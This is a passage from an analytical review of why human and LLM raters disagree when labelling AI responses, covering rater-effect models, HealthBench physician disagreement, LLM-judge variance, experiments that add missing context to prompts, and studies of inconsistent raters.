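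The formula of Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, makes the reason easy to see. They write the label that rater i gives item j on occasion t as

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

where μ_j is the true value, β_j is error that comes from the item itself, ρ_i is the rater's stable tendency and σ_ijt is momentary noise. The true value and the item's error appear only as a sum. Without a reference answer, nobody can therefore tell whether a response with a low average is poor or whether something about the item misled everyone.

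The last two terms can be separated only when raters label the same item more than once. In an example by Chew and colleagues, a rater without medical knowledge gets a claim about vitamin D wrong twice, while another rater judges a claim about Venus correctly the first time and incorrectly the second. Training would help with the first rater's lack of knowledge, and shorter sessions might help with lapses like the second rater's.

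### Rasch models of harsh and lenient raters

Scores from 1 to 5 are ordered categories, and the step from 4 to 5 may be harder to earn than the step from 2 to 3. The many-facet Rasch model allows for this by working with the odds of moving up one step. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it as

log(P_nijk / P_nij(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

Here P_nijk is the probability that rater j gives response n the rating k on criterion i, θ_n is the quality of the response, δ_i is the difficulty of the criterion, α_j is the severity of the rater, and τ_k is the difficulty of the step from k − 1 to k. Like Bradley–Terry, the model turns a difference between numbers into odds. Suppose the right-hand side is 0 for a rater of average severity, who is then equally likely to give a 4 or a 3. For a rater whose severity is higher by 1, the odds of a 4 against a 3 drop to about 0.37,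 so when this rater gives one of the two, it is a 4 about 27% of the time.

Under this model, two raters can give the same response different scores without either making a mistake. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) concludes that raters do not need to agree as long as each interprets the questions consistently. The model can then estimate each rater's severity and correct for it.

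*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies the model to ratings from OpenAI's early research on training summarisation models with RLHF. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. For the 371 summaries with at least two raters, agreement (weighted kappa) ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Most raters had a severity near zero, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

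Their adjustment changed the ranking of the summarisation systems. On raw averages, a system trained on human-written summaries scored higher than one trained with human feedback. A simpler statistical model with no term for rater severity already reversed these two, so severity alone can't explain the change. Adding severity shifted the ranking further. They fitted the model to each system separately because they couldn't estimate a joint version, so it is unclear whether the adjusted scores of different systems are on a common scale.

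A single severity figure for each rater may also be too simple. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine LLM judges answer ten questions about social media comments, from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. They added a term for each combination of judge and question, and 30 of the 90 terms were statistically significant. All nine judges flagged hateful content more readily than the median human rater. But on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, they were generally stricter than their overall severity predicted.

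The residual is the part of a rating that the statistical model fails to predict, and it is easy to mistake for noise. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* that a large residual may reflect disagreement between raters, a poorly fitting model or some structure that the model leaves out. They fitted separate Rasch models to eight human raters' and 17 LLM judges' ratings of 1,600 summaries. The two groups' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but the sizes of their residuals on individual ratings correlated at only 0.15. When they used only the three human experts and the larger language models, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was only 0.09 for the residuals. A team that used disagreement among LLM judges to find the items on which people disagree would therefore miss most of them.

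### Physicians rating medical answers

HealthBench is a dataset for evaluating language models' answers to health questions. Physicians read a conversation and a response, and decide whether the response meets a written criterion, such as one about emergency referrals. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. They cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one response to one conversation with one of 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of the cases.

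| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion (rubric) | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician share is small, but it covers only consistent harshness or leniency. Borgohain and Mariathas also removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, and the disagreement rate fell by just 0.06 percentage points. Which physician rates a case can still matter. If one physician cares most about caution and another about clear advice, they may pass the same number of responses overall but disagree on many individual ones. The residual includes this kind of disagreement.

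The criterion share reflects differences in how easy the criteria are to meet. It is a poor measure of disagreement, because physicians can agree that a response fails a demanding criterion. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed disagreement instead of the pass rate, the criterion accounted for only 3.6 to 6.9 per cent of the variance.

The paper interprets the whole residual as inconsistency in judgement, which overstates the inconsistency. Its model has no term for the case, so the residual also includes real differences in quality between responses to the same criterion. The paper's other figures allow a rough correction. For yes/no labels, the variance within a case is half the probability that two raters disagree. Two physicians disagree about 22 per cent of the time, which gives 0.11. Subtracting the physician component leaves about 0.106 for inconsistency, or 58 per cent of the total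 variance. The remaining 23 points or so of the residual are differences between cases that physicians can agree on.

Borgohain and Mariathas cannot say how much of those 58 points is momentary noise, because no physician judged the same case twice. They guess that noise could make up 20 to 40 per cent of the full residual, based on pathology, where one study found that specialists repeated their own earlier reading of borderline biopsies only 53 per cent of the time. For text labelling, Xu and Jurgens cite Abercrombie and colleagues (2025), who found that raters were inconsistent with themselves about 25 per cent of the time across four tasks. Neither study's figure necessarily applies to HealthBench.

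The most useful result for tracing causes comes from a subset of 8,526 cases. In a separate process, physicians had tagged the prompts in this subset by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed twice as much when information was missing, while real medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. This may be because physicians recognise an open medical question and agree that a good answer should acknowledge it, but make different assumptions when a prompt leaves out the patient's age or other symptoms. Under a second set of tags, they also disagreed more often when the prompt had too little context (35.3 per cent of cases) than when it had enough (25.8 per cent).

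These comparisons do not prove that missing information caused the disagreement, because prompts with gaps may also be graded on different criteria. Among HealthBench's seven groups of criteria, the one about seeking context had the highest disagreement rate, at 30.0 per cent. It may be hard to judge whether a response asked for enough context even when everyone reads the prompt the same way. A stronger test would add the missing details to the same prompts and collect new labels.

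The small number of raters per case is another limit. Because 94.1 per cent of the cases had exactly two physician graders, nearly every disagreement is one vote against one. Without a majority to compare with, a rare mistake by one physician cannot be distinguished from a deep division in the profession.

Little else predicted where physicians would disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement from the medical specialty, the length and wording of the text, and embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning). On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, simple text features reached 0.58 and embeddings 0.485. Disagreement was highest for responses of middling quality, which would make sense if small quality gaps cause many disputes. Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic, because a case can only have a pass rate near 50 per cent if its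 raters disagree.

### LLM judges and the meaning of "prompt"

In studies of LLM judges, the choice of judge often has a large effect. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) proposes a framework called total evaluation error, which applies generalizability theory to tests that rely on language models. In one application, using the safety benchmark AILuminate, three LLM judges decided whether each of 141 responses was safe, and Messing varied the wording of their instructions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance, differences between items for 20.8, disagreement between judges over particular items for 16.7, and judges' differing reactions to the wording for 12.4. The wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5 per cent.

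These are shares of the variance of the average safety score, not of single verdicts. In simplified form, the variance of an average over N items and M judges is

V_item / N + V_judge / M + V_item×judge / (N × M) + further terms

Differences between items largely cancel out over 141 items, but differences between judges are averaged over only three judges. Before averaging, the variance between items is roughly twenty times the variance in the judges' average strictness, and disagreement over particular items is about fifty times the variance in strictness. For a single verdict, the pattern therefore resembles HealthBench, in that the rater's general leniency matters little and the combination of rater and case matters a great deal. The 43.8 per cent matters to someone reporting a model's overall safety score, because testing more items with the same judge would not reduce that part of the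 error.

The choice of judge can also affect individual scores more than what is being judged. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) tested every combination of person, language model and way of asking for the rating. The choice of model explained more of the variance in the ratings than the person being rated did.

In Messing's safety test, the 0.5 per cent attributed to the "prompt" covers only the wording of the instructions given to the judge. The user's request is part of the item, so any disagreement it causes counts towards the item or the combination of item and judge. Messing also admits only wordings that keep the task and the answer format the same, which rules out underspecified versions. The figure is therefore not evidence that unclear prompts hardly matter.

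Another of Messing's experiments shows how much that rule affects the result. It used MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key instead of a judge, so "prompt" here means the instructions to the models taking the test. Differences among four equivalent wordings accounted for 2.7 per cent of the variance in the average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses ran on until they were cut off. Messing excluded this wording, but calculates that counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance to 70 per cent.

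### Why the two counts differ

People who sort disagreements by hand look for a reason in the content of each dispute. A variance split shows which part of the rating process the labels vary with, but not why. A cause that has its own category under one method can therefore be grouped with different causes under the other.

| What happened | Category when sorting by hand | Place in a variance split with repeated labels |
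|---|---|---|
| Raters read a vague prompt differently | Task underspecification | Interaction of rater and item |
| Raters have different tastes | Response style | Interaction of rater and item |
| Some raters miss a fault in the response | Errors | Interaction if they would miss it again, otherwise momentary noise |
| A rater clicks the wrong button | None | Momentary noise |
| A rater gives everything low scores | None | Rater severity |
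| All raters reject a bad response | Not in the sample | Differences between responses |
| All raters share a false belief | Not in the sample | Differences between responses |

When a dataset has no repeated labels, as is the case with HealthBench, the interactions can't be separated from momentary noise. A large residual could then come from any mix of underspecified prompts, raters' tastes, missed faults and wrong clicks.

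In HealthBench, physicians disagree on 28 per cent of the cases with missing information and 13 per cent of the others. Missing information therefore roughly doubles the rate of disagreement, yet the uncertainty tags explain only about 3 per cent of the variance in disagreement. That figure is low because it measures how well the tags predict whether physicians will disagree on a particular case, and physicians still agree on most cases with missing information.

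Another measure is the number of disputes that would disappear if the missing information were supplied. Physicians disagreed on about 1,640 of the 8,526 tagged cases, and about 960 of these had missing information. If the disagreement rate in cases with missing information fell from 28.0 to about 13.3 per cent, the rate in the other cases, there would be some 500 fewer disputes, or 31 per cent of the total. This assumes that the missing information causes the whole difference between the two rates, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate. It is still ten times the share of variance, even though both figures come from the same data.

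The 31 per cent is more closely comparable to the 20 and 22 per cent that Zhang and colleagues attribute to underspecification, since all three are shares of disputes, but they measure different things. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair if an unclear prompt was among the visible reasons for the dispute, even if the raters would also have disagreed about length. The HealthBench calculation removes only the disagreement above the normal rate. A prompt can contribute to a dispute and still not be worth rewriting if the raters would then disagree about something else.

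## Do raters agree once an unclear prompt is clarified?

The HealthBench comparison could not show whether missing information caused the extra disagreement. Testing that requires an experiment that adds only the missing information and leaves the request and both responses unchanged. If raters then agree more, or their preferences reverse when the added information changes, the prompt was at least part of the cause. In the experiments closest to this design, people agreed slightly more once they had context and LLM judges agreed considerably more, but much disagreement remained.

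### Adding context to chat prompts

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, started with 3,580 prompts from five datasets for comparing chat models. Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) agreed that 1,881 of them needed more context. For these prompts, the models wrote follow-up questions, each with a set of possible answers. The researchers kept only the questions that all three models rated as important, about nine per prompt. GPT-4o then picked one answer to each question so that the answers together described one consistent user. People who checked the questions and answers for 154 of the prompts considered about 76 per cent of the questions important and about 90 per cent of the answer sets realistic.

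One of the prompts is "Is coffee good for you?", with the follow-up question "Do you have hypertension?" (high blood pressure) and the answer "Yes". Suppose response A describes antioxidants and alertness, while response B lists fewer benefits but warns that caffeine can raise blood pressure. Without the context, a rater who pictures a healthy adult may prefer A, and one who pictures someone with hypertension may prefer B. With the context, both have a reason to choose B. If GPT-4o had picked "No", both would have had a reason to choose A.

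The study compared three pairs of chat models. In the condition that tests the prompt as a cause, the judges saw the context but the chat models did not. For each pair of models, three people judged the responses to each of 100 prompts, and panels of five LLM judges did the same task on a larger scale. Agreement here means the average share of votes that match the most common vote on a pair of responses.

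| Models compared | People, no context | People, with context | LLM judges, no context | LLM judges, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 68.0% | 78.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 64.0% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 73.2% | 81.0% |

The paper summarises its gains as 3 to 10 points. In the table, the gains for LLM judges are all statistically significant, and those for people are not. Adding context removed about 30 per cent of the LLM judges' minority votes but only 9 to 16 per cent of people's.

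This measure also overstates agreement. Three people who each chose between A and B by tossing a coin would score 75 per cent on average, because at least two of them always match. If 15 per cent of their random votes were ties, they would still score about 66 per cent. The human panels were therefore not far above chance, with or without context.

The experiment clarified the rating criteria as well as the prompt, and either change could have raised agreement. Before giving an overall preference, people who saw the context had to mark whether each response satisfied each follow-up answer. The LLM judges were instructed to make the same check and to choose the response that incorporated more of the context. This checklist might also explain why agreement rose more among the LLM judges, since they may apply it more mechanically than people do.

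Many of the follow-up questions concerned length, format, tone or level of detail, which are more a matter of taste than of interpretation. When GPT-4o sorted the original 3,580 prompts, it classed 76 per cent as open-ended, 18 per cent as lacking essential information and only 2 per cent as open to several interpretations. The gain in agreement therefore comes partly from clarifying what the user asked and partly from telling raters whose taste to apply.

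### Reversed rankings and reasons for a choice

Adding context reversed LLM judges' ranking of the models in all three pairs. GPT-4o won 39 per cent of comparisons with Gemini 1.5 Flash and lost 53 per cent without context, but won 54 per cent and lost 46 per cent with it, on the same responses. People's rankings did not reverse in any pair. They favoured Gemini over GPT-4o by 49 to 40 per cent without context and by 51 to 41 per cent with it. Their ranking of these two models reversed only when the chat models also had the context and wrote new responses. That comparison no longer tests the prompt's effect on the rating, because the responses changed too.

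Longer input alone can change a language model's answers. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words before benchmark questions. Overall accuracy usually changed little, but the average change on individual questions, up or down, reached 13.6 percentage points for one model on one benchmark. A question's ambiguity did not predict the change. They tested question answering instead of judging, and added far more text than nine follow-up questions would, so their result does not show that length caused the reversed rankings. But a study of LLM judges should include a control with irrelevant context of the same length, and *Contextualized Evaluations* compares relevant context only with no context.

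Malaviya and colleagues also asked judges to explain their choices. GPT-4o sorted the explanations into surface-level reasons, such as style, tone and length, and content-level reasons, such as relevance and correctness. With context, the share of surface-level reasons fell by 5 to 7 points. Part of this drop comes from how the reasons were categorized, because "context adherence" counts as a content-level reason, which judges can give only when there is context.

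### Fixing what the searcher wants

Search researchers have a similar problem when they test a search engine by asking people to grade how relevant each retrieved text is to a query. Older test collections included a narrative, a short description of what the searcher wanted, but newer ones often contain only the query. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, had two new annotators grade texts for each of the 43 queries in a popular collection. On a four-grade scale, kappa between the old and new annotators ranged from 0.17 to 0.28 across four groups.

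The new annotators also wrote down what they thought each searcher wanted. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one imagined a patient's brother or sister who wondered what lay ahead. The other imagined a medical setting in which only the specific types mattered, and kappa was 0.06. For "is cdg airport in main paris", kappa was 0.08, although both annotators imagined someone who wanted the distance or travel time. They disagreed about what counted as partly relevant. One accepted texts about the cost of the journey, while the other required at least the airport's position. A clearer query could have helped in the dysarthria case, but the airport case needed clearer definitions of the grades.

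Parry and colleagues then fixed the intent of three queries on which agreement had been low, middling and high. They chose two narratives for each query, gave one to each half of the annotators, and measured kappa again. Kappa was higher for the middling-agreement query than for the low-agreement one, by 24 per cent in one group and 46 per cent in the other. For the high-agreement query, it was 19 per cent higher than for the middling one in one group and 8 per cent lower in the other.

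Parry and colleagues conclude that a fixed narrative reduces ambiguity, but these percentages compare different queries, not the same query before and after annotators received a narrative. Even with narratives, the difficult query had lower agreement than the middling one in both groups. If different guesses about the searcher's intent had caused all the disagreement, the narratives should have brought the three queries to a similar level, so something else probably contributed. Parry and colleagues suspect the wording of the query, whichever narrative applies, but three queries are too few to settle the matter.

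Disagreement over individual texts had little effect on the ranking of search systems. The rankings from the old and new grades had a Kendall's tau between 0.88 and 0.90, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Malaviya and colleagues, by contrast, chose chat models that were next to each other on a public leaderboard, so a small shift in the labels can reverse their order.

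### When context decides the winner

Context can also reverse which response is better. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, built more than 11,000 examples in which each of two responses is better under a different context. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and the history of the topping, and the other covers sales and supply chains. The first should be preferred if the user is a student writing for a nutrition class, and the second if the user is preparing for a business competition.

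In a small blind check, people chose the intended response 97 per cent of the time when the context was a short criterion and 95 per cent when it was a scenario like the two above. Missing context can therefore account for nearly all the disagreement about a pair of responses. The check doesn't show how often it does so in ordinary data, because these examples, written by GPT-4 Turbo, were designed to make the choice easy once the context was known.

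Pitis and colleagues also separate two ways in which a reward model can misjudge an unclear prompt. Let z be a possible context, p(z) its probability given the prompt, and Δ_z the true lead of one response over the other in that context. They define the true lead on the bare prompt as the average of Δ_z over the contexts. With p̂ and Δ̂ for the reward model's estimates, the error in the lead is at most

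Σ p(z)·|Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z|·|p(z) − p̂(z)|

The first sum measures errors in comparing the responses within a context, and the second measures errors in estimating how likely each context is. For the earlier prompt "Compute the variance of 2, 4, 6", suppose that 70 per cent of users mean a sample and 30 per cent mean a whole population. If the answer 4 leads 8/3 by 2 for a sample and trails by 2 for a population, its true lead is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8. A reward model that predicts both leads exactly but weights the two contexts equally predicts an overall lead of 0. The whole error comes from the second sum, so correcting it takes more information about users rather than more knowledge of statistics.

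Models do not always use the context they receive. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) keeps a request and four candidate replies fixed and changes only the user's situation. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order, with either plenty of credit or just enough for the self-serve urn. Eight recent models chose a suitable reply in both situations in only 24 to 66 per cent of cases. An LLM judge that keeps its original label after a clarification may have overlooked the new detail.

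### Labelling a question by what follows it

A clarifying question is hard to rate because its value depends on the user's reply and the answer that follows. A rater who sees only the question may mark it down for not answering. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, let the conversation continue before they assign the label. They use factual questions that human annotators have answered in different ways, and treat each answer as the one a particular user expects. A language model plays each user and replies to the clarifying question, and the assistant then answers. The clarifying question's score is the share of users who get the answer they expected. They score direct answers the same way and prefer them in a tie, which discourages needless questions.

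Suppose one user wants the sample variance of 2, 4, 6 and another wants the population variance. The direct answer "4" is right for only the first user, so it scores 0.5. Asking "Are these numbers a sample or the whole population?" scores 1 if the assistant then gives each user the right number. If both users wanted the sample variance, both responses would score 1 and the tie would go to the direct answer.

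Zhang, Knox and Choi trained three small language models on these labels, and the models' answers scored between 32.8 and 36.5 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both missing and wrong answers. Models trained on labels from a conventional reward model, which saw only the clarifying question, scored between 28.3 and 30.9. Scores also rose on questions with only one accepted answer, so part of the gain probably has another source. The simulated users may have given hints, since their instructions contained the expected answer. The researchers discarded replies that stated the answer outright, but other replies could still have narrowed the options.

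### Detecting underspecified prompts

Ambiguity can be easier to notice than a missing fact. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that the wording of an ambiguous request contains its competing readings, whereas a request that omits a fact may look complete. A detector also has to recognise which gaps matter, because a missing detail can change a preference label only if it could change which response is better. *When to Stop Asking* (2026) notes that few studies of language models check whether the conclusion could still change.

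Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a language model to classify questions as fully specified or underspecified. The model was right on 77 per cent of 150 questions checked by an expert. On four benchmarks, it flagged between 16 and 53 per cent of the questions as underspecified. These shares are rough because the model's error rate must vary between benchmarks. If it wrongly flagged 23 per cent of clear questions on every benchmark, it would not have flagged as few as 16 per cent of the questions on any of them.

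The question in the paper's title comes from one of the benchmarks. GPT-4o answered "Leicester City", but the reference answer was "Manchester City". That reference answer depends on a loose reading of the question, because Manchester City does not play in the Championship, the second tier of English football. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle had language models rewrite the flagged questions to remove the gaps. Scores rose in seven of eight comparisons, in one case from 34.6 to 51.8 per cent. They describe these gains as an upper limit, because the rewriting models saw the reference answers and could choose details that led to them.

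Training a model to recognise when to ask for clarification has had limited success. In one test by Zhang, Knox and Choi, a model's decisions to ask or answer matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for random decisions. A separate model trained only for this decision reached 59.0 per cent.

Clarifying every prompt is not a safe alternative to detecting the unclear ones. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that language models met 41.1 per cent of unstated requirements. Spelling out every requirement did not consistently help, because requirements can conflict and models have trouble following many at once.

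### Can added context invent a preference?

The main objection to these experiments is that the added context may describe a preference the user never had. For the prompt "Is coffee good for you?", GPT-4o supplied the detail about blood pressure without anyone asking the user. Agreement after clarification is weak evidence about the original dispute, because any rule that clearly favours one response can make raters agree, including an instruction to favour short answers.

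A context can easily be made to fit a label after the fact, as results from Pitis and colleagues show. They took real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two responses, and asked GPT-4 to guess the missing context. When GPT-4 was given only the prompt and the two responses, its guess raised their reward model's accuracy from 77.2 to 78.1 per cent. When it was also told which response the user had chosen, accuracy rose to 90.9 per cent. They note that, in the extreme, the context could simply name the winner, which would make the label easy to predict without explaining why the user chose that response.

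A fairer test is whether a context predicts labels that were not used to write it. Pitis and colleagues ran this test with five invented user profiles. GPT-4 Turbo labelled pairs as each user would, then inferred a profile from some of those labels. On other pairs, the reward model predicted the user's label correctly 52.8 per cent of the time without a profile, 76.2 per cent with one inferred from 32 labels and 80.3 per cent with the true profile. The inferred profiles therefore helped predict labels beyond those they came from, though both the users and their labels were artificial.

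Real users also appear to leave out information they care about. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied three junior researchers who used an AI agent that searches the literature and writes reports. In 203 conversations, the researchers rephrased their first query after reading an answer, and 176 of the final queries contained information missing from the first. The additions included limits such as a period or place (45 per cent), technical terms (37 per cent) and preferences about the answer (33 per cent). When Wen and colleagues removed such details from benchmark queries, the reports met fewer of the original requirements, and the agents usually did not detect the omissions.

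The 176 out of 203 figure does not apply to queries in general, because the sample includes only conversations in which the user rephrased the query. Some users may also have formed the preference they added while reading the first answer. Even so, a real person chose these details, which makes them better evidence of intent than the answers GPT-4o picked.

The objection matters less if the aim is only to test what affects a label. If raters change which response they prefer when told about the user's blood pressure, the label depends on that fact, whoever the original user was. But a label collected under an invented context is valid only for the prompt and context together. Attaching it to the prompt alone trains the reward model to judge answers about coffee as if every user had hypertension.

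### The disagreement that remains

In the experiment by Malaviya and colleagues, 29 to 34 per cent of people's votes differed from the most common vote without context, and 25 to 29 per cent did with it. Each pair had three votes, so people disagreed on at least 38 per cent of the pairs even with context. Agreement was higher, at 79 to 82 per cent, when one response satisfied more of the follow-up answers than the other. Context seems to help most when it is relevant to a difference between the responses, although the responses in these pairs may also have differed more in quality.

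In the human check of PairPref, two annotators agreed on whether the user's preference applied in 99 per cent of 400 situations, but they accepted exactly the same set of replies in only 62 per cent. That is a strict test because they had to agree on all four replies, and they agreed on 88 per cent of individual replies. Even so, annotators who agreed on what the user needed often differed on which replies were good enough.

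Differences in taste explain only some of the disagreement that remains after a prompt is clarified. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that agreement fell when the systems being compared were close in quality and rose when the researchers kept only three clearly different ones. A clearer prompt also doesn't fix raters' mistakes or vague rating instructions, which *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) treats as a separate source of disagreement.

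The HealthBench figures suggested that supplying missing information would remove at most about 31 per cent of disputes. In Malaviya and colleagues' study, dissenting votes fell by 9 to 16 per cent when people had context, and even that drop may be due to chance or to the clearer rating criteria. The two figures measure different things, but both suggest that most disagreement between raters would remain if the prompt were clearer.

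## When is the rater mistaken?

Some of the disagreement that remains after a prompt is clarified comes from raters' mistakes. Slips and false beliefs count as mistakes because the rater would withdraw the resulting label once they understood the task and the facts. Two other kinds of label can look the same in the data, but they are not mistakes in this sense because the rater had no settled preference to report.

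- A slip. The rater knows that 4 is the sample variance of 2, 4, 6 but clicks on the wrong response, or reads past the word "sample".
- A stable false belief. The rater thinks that a sample variance divides by the number of values and marks down the correct answer every time. The belief can also concern the task itself, as it did for some raters of DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations.
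- A constructed preference. The rater has no view on whether a derivation should be long or short and forms one on the spot from whatever stands out, such as neat formatting. On another day, something else may stand out.
- A non-attitude. The rater sees nothing to choose between two replies to "Hello", but the form demands an answer, so the rater gives one.

Raters can catch a slip by looking again, and an explanation can correct a false belief. A constructed preference, one the rater forms while rating, is harder to call wrong because the rater had a reason for it at the time, but clearer criteria may make it more consistent. When the rater has no preference (a non-attitude), the accurate record is a tie or no label.

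Survey researchers and psychologists described the last two long before RLHF. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. The psychologist Paul Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when asked rather than recall one they already hold. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues apply both ideas to preference data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) and try to measure how often raters contradict themselves.

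### Different scores for similar prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, people chat with language models and score the responses. In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness. Ghafouri and colleagues used embeddings to find pairs of similar prompts scored by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart.

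| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum similarity (1 = identical) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Pairs compared | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Some raters contradict themselves sharply. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate the same controls while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

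The overall rates are less reliable than these examples, because responses to similar prompts do not always deserve similar scores. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, the responses differed, so one may have been better.

The median of 56.4 per cent is also hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 19.9 per cent. It probably comes from a much larger pool in the paper's appendix, where the same similarity threshold yields 43,933 pairs, 54.9 per cent of them inconsistent. More than 26,000 of the pairs in that appendix have identical prompts. In PRISM, people score several models' answers to the same message, so many of these pairs probably contain different answers, and a rater can give a good answer 90 and a bad one 40 without being inconsistent.

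For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept the 44 PRISM pairs in which the prompt, response and model were identical. The two scores in a pair differed by 35 points on average. They classed 25 of the pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as signs of confusion or inattention, and one as a real but unsettled view. These counts come from a small set of known contradictions, so they do not show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

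The classification also depends on the content, since nobody asked the raters what they were thinking. The researchers classified all 18 pairs involving greetings, thanks and similar messages as non-attitudes, because they could not imagine a preference that would explain the scores. But a slip with the slider would look the same. One of the repeated exchanges, a reply to someone giving thanks for investment advice, is so specific that both scores may come from a single conversation rather than separate occasions.

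In PluriHarms, the problem lies in the prompts. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 variants of each seed prompt, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and allowed up to two variants of the same seed into the final set. Two prompts may therefore be similar because they are variants of one request, written to deserve different scores.

The 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the prompts in four of those pairs differ in harmfulness. In one of the four, the first prompt is about how a school records and shares grades, and the second is about what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. Their average scores were 28.4 and 51.1, so a rater who matched the average on both would count as inconsistent. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs of scores differed in the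 direction the researchers expected from a sensible rater.

The other three pairs give better evidence, because the researchers judged them to be the same request in different words. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of these comparisons. The rate was 5 per cent for two harmless questions about the education of bank executives, 22 per cent for two about finding weaknesses in an app, and 24 per cent for the reactor prompts. The prompts may still be partly responsible. On average, raters scored the reactor prompt that mentions ignoring alarms 15 points higher than the other, so many apparently saw a real difference.

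### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

According to the paper's abstract, filtering out highly inconsistent raters in PluriHarms reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifts mean ratings by more than 13 points. But the details in the appendix support smaller effects.

The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent and the less consistent half of the raters. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one moves the overall mean by half the gap, or about 6.6 points. Ghafouri and colleagues also repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 of the 150 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The published 18.6 per cent seems to be the sum of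 the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7 per cent. Removing the less consistent raters changed only 11.3 per cent of the verdicts.

Ordinary data would probably show fewer reversals. Li and colleagues deliberately filled PluriHarms with borderline prompts, and a small shift in the ratings can move one across the line at 50.

It is also doubtful that the filter removes mistaken raters. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, rather than comparing similar prompts. They measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme and divided that by the variation in random groups of the same rater's scores. By this measure, a rater who scores every privacy prompt at about 70 looks more consistent than one who separates a mild privacy question from a serious one, although the task requires raters to make that distinction.

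The more consistent raters also judged the prompts more harmful on average, so filtering out inconsistent raters makes the standard stricter as well as changing the amount of noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. In their study, raters' backgrounds and psychological traits did not predict who would be inconsistent, which rules out simple screening at recruitment.

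### Can raters explain their own labels?

One way to tell a slip from a considered judgement is to ask the rater for reasons. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how far such reasons can be trusted. Fifty online workers compared pairs of chatbot responses. After some choices, the workers saw their chosen response on a new page and were asked why it was better. In 200 cases, the page secretly showed the response they had rejected instead.

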